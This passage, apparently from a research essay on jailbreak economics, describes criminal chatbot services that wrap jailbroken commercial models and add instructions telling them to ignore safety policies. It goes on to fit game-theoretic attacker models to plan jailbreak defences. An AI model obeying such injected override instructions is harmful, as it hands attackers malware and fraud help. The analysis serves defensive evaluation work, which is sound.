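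Kriminal's operators told customers that it was not a jailbreak of another company's model, but ThreatDown found that it was mainly xAI's Grok. The website's code listed Grok as the main model, and the chatbot identified itself as Grok when the researchers asked. A chatbot's account of itself is poor evidence on its own, but here it matches the code. The code also listed Claude, which the chatbot didn't confirm. Kriminal added instructions to every request telling the model to ignore its safety policies, so customers didn't have to find a jailbreak themselves.

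Kriminal's price is low even compared with the cost of an easy search. FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would cost $58 to find in July 2026. Four months of Kriminal's cheapest paid plan costs less than that, and the buyer needs no skill. The comparison is rough because Kriminal's chatbot identified itself as Grok 4, an earlier version.

A seller can also afford searches that no single customer would pay for. FAR.AI put the likely cost of a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 above $14,000. Few hobbyists would spend that, but about 1,080 customers paying $12.99 each would cover $14,000 in a month, not counting the cost of running the model. An evaluator who compares the cost of a jailbreak with one attacker's budget could therefore conclude too quickly that the model is safe.

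The seller takes a risk, because the developer can ban the accounts behind the service or patch the jailbreak. Google banned the accounts behind Xanthorox. According to Google's February report, Xanthorox ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, although its sellers advertised it as a custom, self-hosted criminal AI. When many customers depend on one jailbreak, a single fix can stop them all, at least until the seller finds another.

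The number of people who use these services is hard to measure. Kriminal's website listed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, but ThreatDown could not verify these figures. If both were correct, the average user would have sent about eight messages, which suggests that many were only trying it out.

There are other services like Kriminal. In July, *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* (Antipov, 2026) reported that a hacker had turned a Claude jailbreak into a commercial service, and that other criminals were testing the method and passing it on. In September, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) described Luciferus, a subscription service its sellers marketed as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The security company Sophos found that Luciferus could generate malware.

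Buyers often get a bad deal. *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (Vedomosti, December 2026) reported that sellers on the dark web were passing off neural networks as special hacking AI. Experts told the newspaper that buyers were overpaying for ordinary models with safeguards. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details. Buyers may avoid searching for a prompt, but they still have to find an honest seller, and they seem to have little information to help them do so.

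### What the reports miss

Google and Anthropic can describe only the misuse they notice, and careless users are easier to notice. The Iranian group that posed as students pasted in a script containing the address of its own control server and its encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. In one of Anthropic's cases, a thief left passwords and server addresses exposed. Anthropic traced the radio operation after a tip from outside investigators, so it might have missed a similar group that nobody was investigating.

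A short calculation shows how this affects the picture. If a share π of malicious users are careless, and the company detects careless users with probability *d*₁ and careful ones with probability *d*₂, then the careless share among detected users is

π*d*₁ / (π*d*₁ + (1 − π)*d*₂)

If half of malicious users are careless, and the company detects 80% of them but only 10% of the careful ones, careless users make up about 89% of those it finds. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so this bias can't be corrected.

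Some misuse never passes through the company's systems. Google's November 2025 report describes a Russian state group whose malware used Qwen, an openly available model, to write its commands. In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had probably used AI to find and exploit an unknown software flaw, but didn't believe they had used Gemini. It inferred the use of AI from the code's textbook-like explanations and invented severity score, both of which a more careful criminal would have deleted.

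The companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. This selection probably overstates how inventive malicious users are, while the detection problem hides the most careful ones. The two biases need not cancel out. Google also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), a short post about the November report, promotes a Google security product along with the findings.

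A collection of cases also doesn't show how often a tactic succeeds. An evaluator can learn from it that a false story worked once, but not how many people tried one or how many attempts they made. Even when a jailbreak works, the companies can't always tell whether it led to harm. Anthropic can't follow a propaganda campaign once it goes live, so it relies on outside research from then on. Most of the propaganda it found attracted little or no real audience, so getting past the safeguards was of limited use to those operators.

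The reports are therefore much better evidence that a behaviour exists than of how common it is. They can rule out both the claim that all malicious users are sophisticated and the claim that they all give up after a refusal or two.

### How well the rational attacker fits

Even with these gaps, the evidence suggests that the rational attacker model's assumption of a clear goal fits most users in these reports much better than it fits hobbyists, many of whom play for fun. A thief wants data to sell, and a spy wants someone's email. Neither gains anything from a prompt that produces an amusing failure, or from a new trick when an old one still works. But malicious users' goals differ, so an evaluator still can't use a single payoff for all of them.

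Malicious users also try to save money and effort. They steal keys, exploit free trials, share accounts and buy ready-made services. Anthropic argues that agents reduce the skill and labour needed for each attack while leaving the possible gains about the same, which makes less valuable targets worth attacking. A model with an effort term would predict this. The simple allocation game leaves effort out, even though effort seems to explain much of what these users do.

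Worst-case models assume that attackers know the defence, an assumption that fits malicious users poorly. The government groups in Google's first report pasted in prompts that Google could also read, and some people who buy a criminal chatbot don't know which model they are using. Some hobbyists probably know the safeguards better, since they spend hours testing them out of curiosity.

Malicious users also don't seem to look for the best attack on a given model. In the cases Google and Anthropic describe, they usually reuse the first method that works or go without the answer the model refused to give. Contestants search harder because the jailbreak itself earns the prize, whereas a criminal needs it for one step in a larger job and can often complete that step another way.

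An attacker model for these users should therefore include more than attack families. It should also cover buying access, stealing a key, switching to a less protected model and working without AI. If a developer makes one model harder to jailbreak, some attackers will choose one of these options instead, so the fall in successful jailbreaks will overstate the harm prevented.

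## Choosing a model of imperfect choice

An evaluator who stops assuming that attackers always choose the best response needs another model of how they choose. A usable model predicts what share of people will pick each option. Economists and psychologists have proposed many such models, and researchers have tested several on volunteers playing the attacker in a simplified airport game.

### Models that score every option

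Quantal response keeps the payoffs *U*ᵢ from the allocation game but makes the attacker's choice partly random:

*q*ᵢ = exp(λ*U*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(λ*U*ₖ)

Here *q*ᵢ is the share of people who choose option *i*, and λ measures how strongly payoffs affect their choices. If λ is 0, people choose at random. As λ grows, more of them choose the best option, and in the limit they all play a best response.

The ratio of two options' shares is exp(λ(*U*ᵢ − *U*ⱼ)), so only the difference in payoff matters. Yang and colleagues fitted λ to the choices of 80 people in their gate game and got 0.55. At that value, a gate worth 2 points more than another attracts three times as many players, but one worth 0.1 points more attracts only about 6% more. Players therefore often choose a slightly worse gate but rarely choose a much worse one.

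The size of λ depends on the units of payoff. If Yang and colleagues had measured payoffs in tenths of a point, the same choices would have given a λ of 0.055. So an evaluator can't simply apply a λ from a game with small cash prizes to jailbreaking.

In 2013, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, proposed subjective utility quantal response. (They are a different group from the Nguyen and colleagues who examined jailbreak benchmarks.) Their model keeps the exponential formula but replaces the expected payoff with a weighted sum of whatever the attacker can see. In the gate game, that is the chance of a guard, the reward and the penalty:

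*S*ᵢ = *w*₁*c*ᵢ + *w*₂*R*ᵢ + *w*₃*P*ᵢ

*q*ᵢ = exp(*S*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(*S*ₖ)

A fully rational player multiplies each payoff by its probability. This model simply adds up weighted terms for guard coverage, reward and penalty, which is crude, but people may well choose by simple rules of this kind. The fitted weights were −9.85 for guard coverage, 0.37 for the reward and 0.15 for the penalty, so ten extra percentage points of coverage put players off as much as losing 2.7 points of reward. Players were more wary of the guards than expected payoff justified. At a gate with average coverage, a reward of 5.5 points and a penalty of 5.5, a fully rational player would treat the same increase in coverage as a loss of only about 1.8 points of reward.

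Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, changes how people perceive the payoffs and probabilities:

prospect of *i* = π(*c*ᵢ)*V*(*P*ᵢ) + π(1 − *c*ᵢ)*V*(*R*ᵢ)

The value function *V* turns a gain *x* into *x*^α and a loss of *x* into −θ*x*^β. Typical values are 0.88 for α and β, which makes each extra point matter a little less than the one before, and 2.25 for θ, which makes losses hurt more than twice as much as equal gains please. The weighting function is

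π(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.64, people treat a 5% chance as if it were about 12%, and high probabilities as lower than they are. The gate that was worth 1.51 points in the earlier example has a prospect of about −0.5, so someone who follows prospect theory would expect to feel worse off for opening it. In its basic form, the theory has no randomness, so everyone picks the option with the highest prospect.

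### Models of reasoning and stopping

Level-*k* reasoning limits how far people think ahead. A level-0 player chooses at random or does something obvious, a level-1 player plays a best response to level 0, and so on:

strategy at level *k* = best response to the strategy at level *k* − 1

The parameter *k* is the number of steps a person takes before stopping. Yang and colleagues left this model out of their tests because their players could see the guard probabilities and so didn't need to guess what the defender was thinking. That reason doesn't apply to most jailbreakers, who can't see the safeguards.

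Satisficing, which many of the hobbyists seemed to do when they stopped at "good enough", drops the comparison between options altogether. *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (2025) uses the term "aspiration level" for the bar that an option has to clear. Suppose someone goes down a list in order, and option *n* has a chance *g*ₙ of being good enough. They end up with option *n* if it passes and everything above it failed:

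*q*ₙ = *g*ₙ(1 − *g*₁)(1 − *g*₂) … (1 − *g*ₙ₋₁)

If every option has a 30% chance of passing, the first gets 30% of the choices, the second 21% and the third about 15%, although they are equally good. Quantal response would divide the choices evenly. Researchers can therefore use the order of a list to distinguish the two models.

Satisficing need not be a mistake. If each look at a new option costs *c*, and the values *X* of new options are independent draws from a known distribution, the best aspiration level *A* is the one at which another look only just pays for itself:

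average of max(*X* − *A*, 0) = *c*

If values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the aspiration level is 8 when each look subtracts 0.2 from the payoff, and 5 when each look subtracts 1.25. A person with less time should accept a lower value. The model also needs a rule for people who never find anything that meets their aspiration level, such as the stopping rule in the competition section.

### Eight gates and three guards

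In *Improved Computational Models of Human Behavior in Security Games* (2011), Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues had 40 people each play 35 versions of the gate game. The 2013 study used 70 versions and, according to the paper, had 80 to 91 players for each. Players started with 50 cents and gained or lost a cent per point.

For each of seven sets of payoffs, the experimenters worked out several guard plans, each the best against a particular kind of attacker. One plan was designed for fully rational attackers, and others for attackers who followed quantal response or prospect theory. COBRA, the leading method at the time, was designed for attackers who might pick any gate within a fixed margin of their best option, and it maximized the defender's payoff if they picked whichever of those gates was worst for the defender. A "maximin" plan maximized the defender's payoff at the worst gate of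 all.

The table gives the defender's average payoff in two of the seven sets, calculated from the plans and choices in the paper's appendix. Judging by the percentages for game B, probably only about 60 people played it.

| Attacker the plan prepared for | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal response (λ = 0.76) | 0.21 | −0.68 |
| COBRA | −0.38 | −1.11 |
| Maximin | −0.55 | −1.36 |
| Prospect theory (standard parameters) | −0.76 | −0.98 |
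| Fully rational | −1.59 | −0.97 |

Quantal response came first in both games, but the fully rational plan came last in one and second in the other. The quantal response plans beat the fully rational plan by a statistically significant margin in six of the seven sets, all except game B. They beat COBRA in five and the standard prospect theory plan in all seven, though a few of these results were significant only at the 10% level.

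The result in game A shows how a plan designed for a fully rational attacker can go wrong. As the theory recommends, the plan made all eight gates worth about 1.65 points to the player. By convention, the attacker is assumed to break the tie in the defender's favour, which here means opening gate 6 and giving the defender 2.67 points. Only 23% of players opened gate 6, while 36% opened gate 8, which had a guard just 7% of the time and where the defender lost about 4 points on average.

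With eight tied gates, quantal response predicts that about an eighth of the players will choose each one, giving the defender a payoff of −0.84. The actual loss was almost twice as large. The weights that Nguyen and colleagues later fitted correctly predict that gate 8 is the most popular, with 46% of the choices. However, they predict only 2% for gate 6, so they are far from perfect in this game.

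Quantal response also predicts individual choices poorly. Like full rationality, it predicts that the gate with the highest expected payoff is the most likely choice, and about two thirds of players did not open that gate. It therefore guessed individual choices no better than full rationality did, but it was much more accurate about the share of players who chose each gate. Yang and colleagues found that the distance between the predicted and actual shares was 0.76 under full rationality and about 0.22 under quantal response. Accuracy about shares is more useful to a defender who faces many attackers.

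Yang and colleagues also tested a version of the formula that made the least guarded gate more attractive. In two of the four new sets of payoffs, the ordinary quantal response plans had left a gate almost unguarded because it offered players little, but more than 10% of players opened it. The modified plan guarded that gate better, and nobody opened it.

### MATCH and the dispute over modelling

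A defender can also try to do without a model of the attacker. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a method of this kind in 2012, which they named MATCH. It assumes that the attacker will probably choose the best option, but limits what the defender can lose if they don't. Let *i** be the attacker's best option. For every other option *i*, the plan must satisfy

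*D*ᵢ*(*c*) − *D*ᵢ(*c*) ≤ β × (*U*ᵢ*(*c*) − *U*ᵢ(*c*))

The left side is what the defender loses when the attacker picks *i* instead of *i**, and the right side is β times what the attacker loses. With β = 1, if the attacker loses half a point by making a mistake, the defender can lose at most half a point. If two options tie, the attacker loses nothing by switching, so the defender must lose nothing either. The plan that failed in game A would break this rule badly. Setting β to 0 gives the same guarantee as maximin, and a very large β gives the ordinary Stackelberg solution.

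Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with quantal response in the gate game, using 104 sets of payoffs, 363 people and 8,823 plays. They kept β at 1 without tuning it. On the 100 new sets of payoffs, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and quantal response in 6. They then refitted λ separately for 15 of the 42, getting values from 0.01 to 1.39, and MATCH still won 8 and lost none. Choosing only cases that MATCH had already won favoured MATCH, but the spread in λ is still a problem for quantal response, because λ shouldn't change so much from one set of payoffs to another if it measures how rational people are.

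In *Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games*, Nguyen, Pita and colleagues (2013) asked whether behavioural models were still useful to a defender. They suspected that quantal response was right to treat choice as partly random but wrong to base it on expected payoff, so their model, subjective utility quantal response, uses a weighted sum of a target's features instead. They fitted the weights to 33 people's choices in ten games, then tested the model on 100 other sets of payoffs. A statistical test found no clear mismatch with the players' choices in 51% of these, compared with 8% for plain quantal response. The comparison was somewhat unfair to plain quantal response, because its λ came from an older experiment. Adding the defender's own rewards and penalties to the sum lowered the new model's figure to 44%.

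They then compared plans based on the new model with MATCH in experiments with 547 people and 11,102 plays. The table counts payoff sets, and a win means a statistically significant difference.

| Contest | Behavioural model won | No clear winner | MATCH won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantal response, online workers (2012) | 6 | 52 | 42 |
| Subjective utility, online workers | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Subjective utility, 27 intelligence experts | 6 | 13 | 3 |
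| Subjective utility, 24 gates, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Subjective utility, 24 gates, refitted weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Subjective utility against an improved MATCH | 5 | 14 | 3 |

The last row matters most for the dispute because the improved MATCH nearly caught up when it used the new model's scores in place of expected payoffs and had a tuned β. So most of the gain seems to have come from knowing what players paid attention to, and less from whether the defender predicted their choices or guarded against deviations.

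The experts had all served in an elite Israeli intelligence unit and are the closest these experiments come to skilled attackers. Fitting plain quantal response to their choices gave a λ of 0.91, against 0.77 for the online workers. The difference is modest. In the model, a gate worth 2 points more than another would attract about six times as many experts and nearly five times as many workers. Skill at real intelligence work did not make the experts fully rational in a game with stated odds. A plan built for fully rational attackers did worse against them than the subjective utility plan in all 22 sets of payoffs, and significantly worse in 19.

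The dispute has not completely ended. In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) compare quantal response with the standard Stackelberg plan in a game about decoys on computer networks. They report gains of 46% to 175% for the defender and attribute them to ties, which arise because real networks contain identical machines that a rational attacker would value equally. They also find that a moderately confused attacker, with λ near 0.5, does more damage than a fully rational one, which is possible only because their game isn't zero-sum. Their attackers were simulated, so the gains show how well the plan performs against the attacker models they chose, and people may not behave like any of those models.

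### Thieves on a train network

Jailbreakers make many choices in a row, but players in the gate game make each choice only once. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* (Dehghani Abbasi, Short and colleagues, 2015) came closer to repeated choice. Its 167 players each played four main games, travelling between six metro stations to collect stars while two officers patrolled. A player who met an officer got no stars on that visit but faced no other penalty. Each journey used some of the player's limited time, and the game had a 10% chance of ending after each visit.

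The study compared ten models by how well they predicted where players went next, but did not measure how much using them would help a defender. The prediction error was 86% for full rationality, 79% for quantal response, 72% for the simplest subjective utility model and 68% for the best model, which added parts of prospect theory. The best model's lead over the simplest subjective utility model could be due to chance (*p* = 0.34).

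Players did the opposite of what prospect theory predicts. They treated probabilities below about 13% as smaller than they were and higher ones as larger, and they seemed to like gains more than they disliked losses. The theory's standard parameters had also performed poorly in the gate game. An evaluator shouldn't assume that findings from gambling experiments apply to attackers.

The weight on distance is the more useful result for jailbreaking, because it shows that researchers can estimate from people's choices how much reward makes up for extra effort. In the simplest subjective utility model, each extra unit of travel lowered a station's score by 0.70 and each star raised it by 0.39, so players would go one unit further for about 1.8 more stars. The weight doesn't show that players were lazy, since travel used up time that a fully rational player would also want to save.

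### Fitting the models to jailbreaking

Plain quantal response can't explain heavy copying. Suppose 20 prompts each work 60% of the time and attackers care only about success. All 20 have the same payoff *U*, so the share of each is

exp(λ*U*) / (20 × exp(λ*U*)) = 1/20

λ cancels out, and the model predicts equal use whether people are careless or careful. Rahman and colleagues prove the same result for tied targets in general. But jailbreakers don't spread themselves evenly over whatever works. Most experts in the fake-news experiment copied existing jailbreaks, although new cover stories also worked.

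A subjective utility model can add the missing reasons. One version would be

*S*ᵢ = *a* × (believed chance of success) − *b* × (minutes of effort) + *d* × ln(votes)

Suppose a copied prompt and an original one are equally likely to work, but 90% of people copy. The difference between their scores must then be ln 9, or about 2.2. If copying takes 5 minutes and writing a new prompt takes 60, an effort weight *b* of 0.04 per minute explains the whole difference. With that weight, the model predicts that a tool that cut the writing time to 10 minutes would reduce copying to about 55%.

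Popularity could explain the same gap. With the logarithm of votes in the formula, use is proportional to votes raised to the power *d*. If *d* is 1 and nothing else matters, a prompt with ten times the votes gets ten times the use, which is the rule that *JailbreaksOverTime* assumed for novices. Popular prompts are usually also the quickest to find, so ordinary forum data can't easily separate popularity from effort. The difference matters to a defender because hiding the vote counts would reduce copying if people follow the crowd, but not if they are saving time. A prompt-sharing site could test which explanation is right by showing votes to only a random half of its visitors.

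Votes may also be evidence that a prompt works, so someone who can't test 20 prompts has a good reason to start with a popular one. A positive *d* would therefore not prove that people copy blindly.

Any model with this exponential form also handles near-copies poorly. If a forum lists nine slight variations of one role-play and a single translation trick, all equally attractive, the model predicts that 90% of attackers will use the role-play. If the analyst first groups the prompts into two attack families, the prediction falls to 50%, even though attackers' behaviour hasn't changed. A nested model, in which people choose a family and then a prompt within it, avoids this problem but needs more parameters and more computation.

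The other models fit narrower parts of the evidence. Satisficing suits the hobbyists who stopped at "good enough" and the malicious users who kept the first story that worked. It would also produce heavy copying even if people had no preference for popular prompts, because people who start at the top of a list and stop early rarely reach the bottom. To estimate a satisficing model, a researcher would need to know the order in which people saw their options as well as what they chose.

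Level-*k* reasoning could describe attackers who think about what the defender will do. A level-0 attacker asks directly or pastes a famous prompt. A level-1 defender blocks famous prompts, and a level-2 attacker expects this and uses an obscure one. The Discord users who asked others to keep their prompts off public sites were reasoning at least that far. But an attacker might also avoid a famous prompt because it failed the last time, so telling foresight from experience requires a record of the attacker's first attempts.

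Prospect theory might matter most for account bans. For someone who values their only account, a ban is a loss, and if they strongly dislike losses, even a small risk of a ban would deter them more than the expected harm suggests. The odd results from the train game are a reason to measure this effect before relying on it.

### What nobody seems to have fitted

Searches of the literature from 2025 onwards found no study that fits any of these five models to people's jailbreak attempts, so evaluators have no published values of λ, effort or popularity weights, or aspiration levels for jailbreakers. The closest work either leaves out the attacker's imperfect choice or studies a different activity. For example, Han and Zhu assume an attacker who always plays a best response, and *To Survive, I Must Defect* (2025) applies quantal response to the target model's replies.

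Research on network intrusion has gone further. *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (2025) used red-team exercises, in each of which 19 or 20 people spent two eight-hour sessions attacking a realistic company network. It used a language model to turn the raw records into structured data, then estimated how strongly each person avoided options with unknown odds. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) describes models of five biases. Its confirmation bias score rises each time an attacker repeats an action that has done worse than they expected. A researcher could compute a similar score from jailbreak logs, but would need to know what the person had expected, which logs don't record.

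Asking language models to play human attackers may not fill the gap, because the models may not adapt as people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that Qwen 2.5 models reasoned to a fixed depth that depended on their size. In a game where players pay into a shared pot, people's contributions fell over time, while the models' stayed level or rose. These are older models, but the difference would matter for jailbreaking, where evaluators largely want to know how people change their behaviour after a refusal.

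### When playing for fun looks like a mistake

Even with good logs, a researcher has to decide what the attacker wanted before calling a choice a mistake. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that different explanations fit the same data equally well.

Take a hobbyist who can use a familiar prompt that works 90% of the time or try a new idea that works 20% of the time, and suppose they choose the new idea in 70% of cases. If success is worth 1 and nothing else counts, the best fit is λ = 0, so the hobbyist looks completely random. Now suppose that trying something new is worth *n* in itself. The model fits the data exactly whenever

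λ × (0.2 + *n* − 0.9) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

This equation holds for a careful person who likes novelty (λ = 10, *n* = 0.78) and for a careless person who likes it more (λ = 1, *n* = 1.55). The researcher can't tell from the 70% figure alone which of them they are observing.

Changing the odds can distinguish the careful hobbyist from the careless one. If the new idea's chance of success rises from 20% to 40%, the careful hobbyist will choose it about 95% of the time and the careless one about 74%. A competition organiser could run this test by randomly varying a challenge's difficulty. Collecting more attempts in an unchanged setting would not help to tell the two apart.

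Subjective utility models have the same difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues set λ to 1, because doubling λ and halving every weight leaves all the predictions unchanged. When they refitted the weights to data from the intelligence experts, all three grew. The experts may have cared more about all three factors or simply chosen less randomly, and the fitted weights are the same either way. We can therefore learn about preferences only from the ratios between weights. The experts gave penalties about two thirds as much weight as rewards, compared with two fifths for the online workers.

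Pooling data from different people can also make consistent choices look random. If half of all jailbreakers always copy prompts and half always write their own, each person is consistent, but the combined data show a 50–50 split. Nguyen and colleagues fitted one set of weights to everyone because they had too few choices from each person. Doing this with jailbreakers would be riskier because their goals differ so much.

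MATCH has the same problem, even though it doesn't predict choices. It limits the defender's loss relative to the attacker's, so the defender must know what the attacker loses by picking a different option. An attacker who enjoys an inefficient attack loses nothing by choosing it, and the limit no longer holds. Only the extreme setting, β = 0, is safe against every goal, but it ignores everything the defender knows about what attackers prefer.

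The problem should be smaller for malicious users, whose goals are usually clearer, but AI companies hold their full logs. Paid competitions are a more practical place to start, because the organiser sets the reward and records the failures. Weights from a competition would still describe contestants, so a researcher would have to check them against whatever the companies can release about real misuse.

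## Testing whether a defence spends effort on the wrong attacks

Some security researchers argue that planning for the strongest attackers wastes effort. If most jailbreakers copy a prompt, try a few changes and stop, developers who prepare for prolonged automated search will put much of their effort into rare attacks and have less left for the ones thousands of people use.

A claim that a defence spends effort on the wrong attacks needs evidence that attackers depart from the best response, and that moving coverage from one attack family to another reduces harm even after attackers react to the move. Nobody seems to have fitted a choice model to jailbreakers, so most of the evidence comes from other areas of security.

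### Attackers who don't compute gradients

Many published attacks on machine learning systems use gradients, which show how each small change to a system's input would affect its output. An attacker can use them to work out which changes will fool the system. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics instead, and that security staff have therefore given low priority to defences against the published attacks.

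Researchers asked a security company for data from its deep learning phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages, most of which were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found tricks that have been around for decades. They found no sign that attackers had computed gradients, either in those pages or in a public database of AI incidents.

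Studying only pages that left the detector unsure can miss the best attacks, because those pages exclude any that fooled it completely. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence on attackers' effort is more useful for jailbreaking. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attack that needs few queries can therefore take a lot of time. They also reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning from four leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human labour.

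Some researchers conclude that a defence can be valuable even if it works only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies similar reasoning to software that detects network intrusions. It argues that defences against gradient attacks add a lot of overhead to this software for little benefit, since attackers can't see inside the detector and outsiders can't normally query it.

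Only part of that argument applies to commercial chatbots. Attackers usually can't see inside them either, but anyone can send them queries. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could follow much the same strategy by making random changes and keeping the best. The paper assumes this behaviour rather than observing it in real attackers. Still, Nasr and colleagues' search program worked in a similar way and beat most of the filters they tested. A developer therefore can't rule out automated searches, even if no jailbreaker ever computes a gradient.

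### Attackers who avoid new work

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, explain simple tactics by the cost of developing new ones. Their attackers use exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of flaws in software. Writing an exploit takes a lot of work, while reusing one takes very little, so an attacker should keep the old one for as long as it pays. In their model, the attacker postpones a new exploit when

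*C* / (*rN*) > *ρ* / (*μ* + *ρ*) × Δ

Here *C* is the cost of developing the exploit, *r* is the revenue from each compromised machine and *N* is the number of target machines. Δ is the extra share of those machines that the new exploit would reach, *μ* is the rate at which owners patch them, and *ρ* is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. If *μ* and *ρ* are equal and the exploit would reach another 10% of machines, the right side is 5%. The attacker then waits if development would cost more than 5% of the revenue from compromising all the target machines.

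A second exploit for the same version of a program usually reaches no new machines. Δ is then zero, and any development cost is a reason to wait. The model therefore predicts that attackers who target many machines will use one exploit per software version.

Allodi and colleagues tested this on two million attack records extracted in 2013 from Symantec's security software. When similar machines suffered two attacks, both usually exploited the same flaw. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% relied on the same exploits. The clearest exception to the prediction was in Internet Explorer 7, where attackers used two exploits for one version. One was largely a rearrangement of the other's code, so writing it would have taken almost no effort, as the model requires. Results for server software were mixed.

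They conclude that defenders waste resources by guarding against every flaw, and that a filter for the exploit in use may sometimes be better than updating the software. They don't apply this to attackers who study one valuable victim and tailor the attack to it. They acknowledge other explanations for the pattern, such as a shortage of people who can write exploits.

The parallel with jailbreaking is imperfect because old software exploits kept working for so long. Allodi and colleagues cite evidence that patches can take more than six months to reach 90% of vulnerable machines. An AI developer, however, can update a hosted model for everyone at once. Most of 0DIN's known jailbreaks stopped working within a few Claude releases, so even a jailbreaker who avoids new work may have to do some fairly often.

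In the model, work-averse attackers develop a new exploit once the old one is no longer worth using. Blocking the popular method therefore gains the defender time, and how much depends on the work the next method takes.

### An invented example

An example with invented numbers can show when worst-case planning misallocates effort. A developer has one unit of coverage to divide among three attack families. Coverage *x* cuts a family's success rate by the fraction *x*, so coverage of one half would cut the success rate of copied prompts from 60% to 30%.

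| | Copied prompts | Hand-made dialogue | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt, undefended | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Effort | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Worst-case coverage | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Success rate per attempt under that coverage | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Share of attackers who then choose it | 85% | 13% | 2% |

The attackers follow a subjective utility model. The share who choose each family is proportional to

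exp(4 × success − 1.88 × effort)

One unit of effort therefore deters attackers as much as a drop of 47 percentage points in their chance of success. Each attacker makes one attempt, and for now every success does the same harm, so the developer's loss is the average chance of success. A best responder ignores effort and picks the attack family most likely to work.

The worst-case plan makes all three families equally likely to succeed, so the developer loses 0.51 whoever attacks. The coverage looks clearly misallocated, because almost half of it goes to automated search, which only 2% of attackers use.

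Suppose the developer reads those shares and moves all the coverage to copied prompts. If attackers kept their habits, the loss would fall to 0.12. But copied prompts would stop working, and attackers would notice. The model predicts that 62% of them would write their own dialogue, 21% would use automated search and 17% would keep copying. The loss would then rise to 0.71, which is higher than the 0.68 loss with no defence.

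A better plan takes this displacement into account. The table compares it with the others, listing coverage in the same order as before.

| Plan | Coverage | Average loss | Loss to a best responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0, 0, 0 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Copied prompts only | 1, 0, 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Worst-case | 0.15, 0.36, 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Behavioural | 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

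Worst-case planning misallocates effort against these attackers, since the behavioural plan lowers the average loss by 0.09. But someone who assumed the shares would stay at 85%, 13% and 2% would have expected a gain of 0.39 from covering only copied prompts.

### Measuring displacement

A developer can check for misallocation by asking how much good a little more coverage would do in each family. With this choice model, the benefit per unit of coverage is

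*s*ᵢ*q*ᵢ × [1 + 4(*p*ᵢ − *L*)]

In this formula, *s*ᵢ is the family's undefended success rate, *q*ᵢ its current share of attackers, *p*ᵢ its current success rate and *L* the average loss. The product *s*ᵢ*q*ᵢ is the benefit if nobody changes method. The bracket reduces this benefit when attackers switch to a method that works better, and raises it when they switch to one that works worse.

Under the worst-case plan every family has the same success rate, so the bracket equals 1. The benefits are 0.51 for copied prompts, 0.10 for hand-made dialogue and 0.02 for automated search, so a little extra coverage does roughly 25 times as much good on copied prompts as on automated search. Under the behavioural plan all three benefits are about 0.25, so moving coverage again would gain little. When the developer covers only copied prompts, the last bit of coverage has a benefit of −0.18, so covering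 those prompts slightly less would reduce the loss.

The developer's logs may give a reasonable estimate of *q*ᵢ, but the number 4, which measures how strongly success rates influence people, is harder to get. To estimate it, the developer would have to change coverage for a random group of users and record what they try next.

The example also leaves out people who quit. Suppose attackers have a fourth option, giving up, which takes no effort and never succeeds. Covering only copied prompts then becomes slightly better than no defence, with an average loss of 0.61 compared with 0.64. The behavioural plan still beats the worst-case plan, with an average loss of 0.36 compared with 0.46. Many jailbreakers give up after a few refusals, so a model in which everyone keeps attacking probably exaggerates the damage from displacement.

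Professional criminals may be more likely to switch to another model than to quit, which lowers the developer's loss without preventing the harm.

### Rare attackers who do great harm

The behavioural plan loses 0.80 to a best responder, so the developer needs to know how many there are. If they account for a share *w* of attempts, the two plans are equally good when

(1 − *w*) × 0.42 + *w* × 0.80 = 0.51

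This gives *w* ≈ 0.24. The behavioural plan wins below that share, and the worst-case plan wins above it.

When some successes do more harm than others, *w* should be a share of attempts weighted by the harm each would do if it succeeded. If 1% of attackers are best responders, and each of their successes would do about 31 times the usual harm, their share is 31 / (31 + 99), or about 24%. Their share is the same if their successes do the usual harm but they make 31 times as many attempts. Crucible's most active user made far more than 31 times the average number of attempts.

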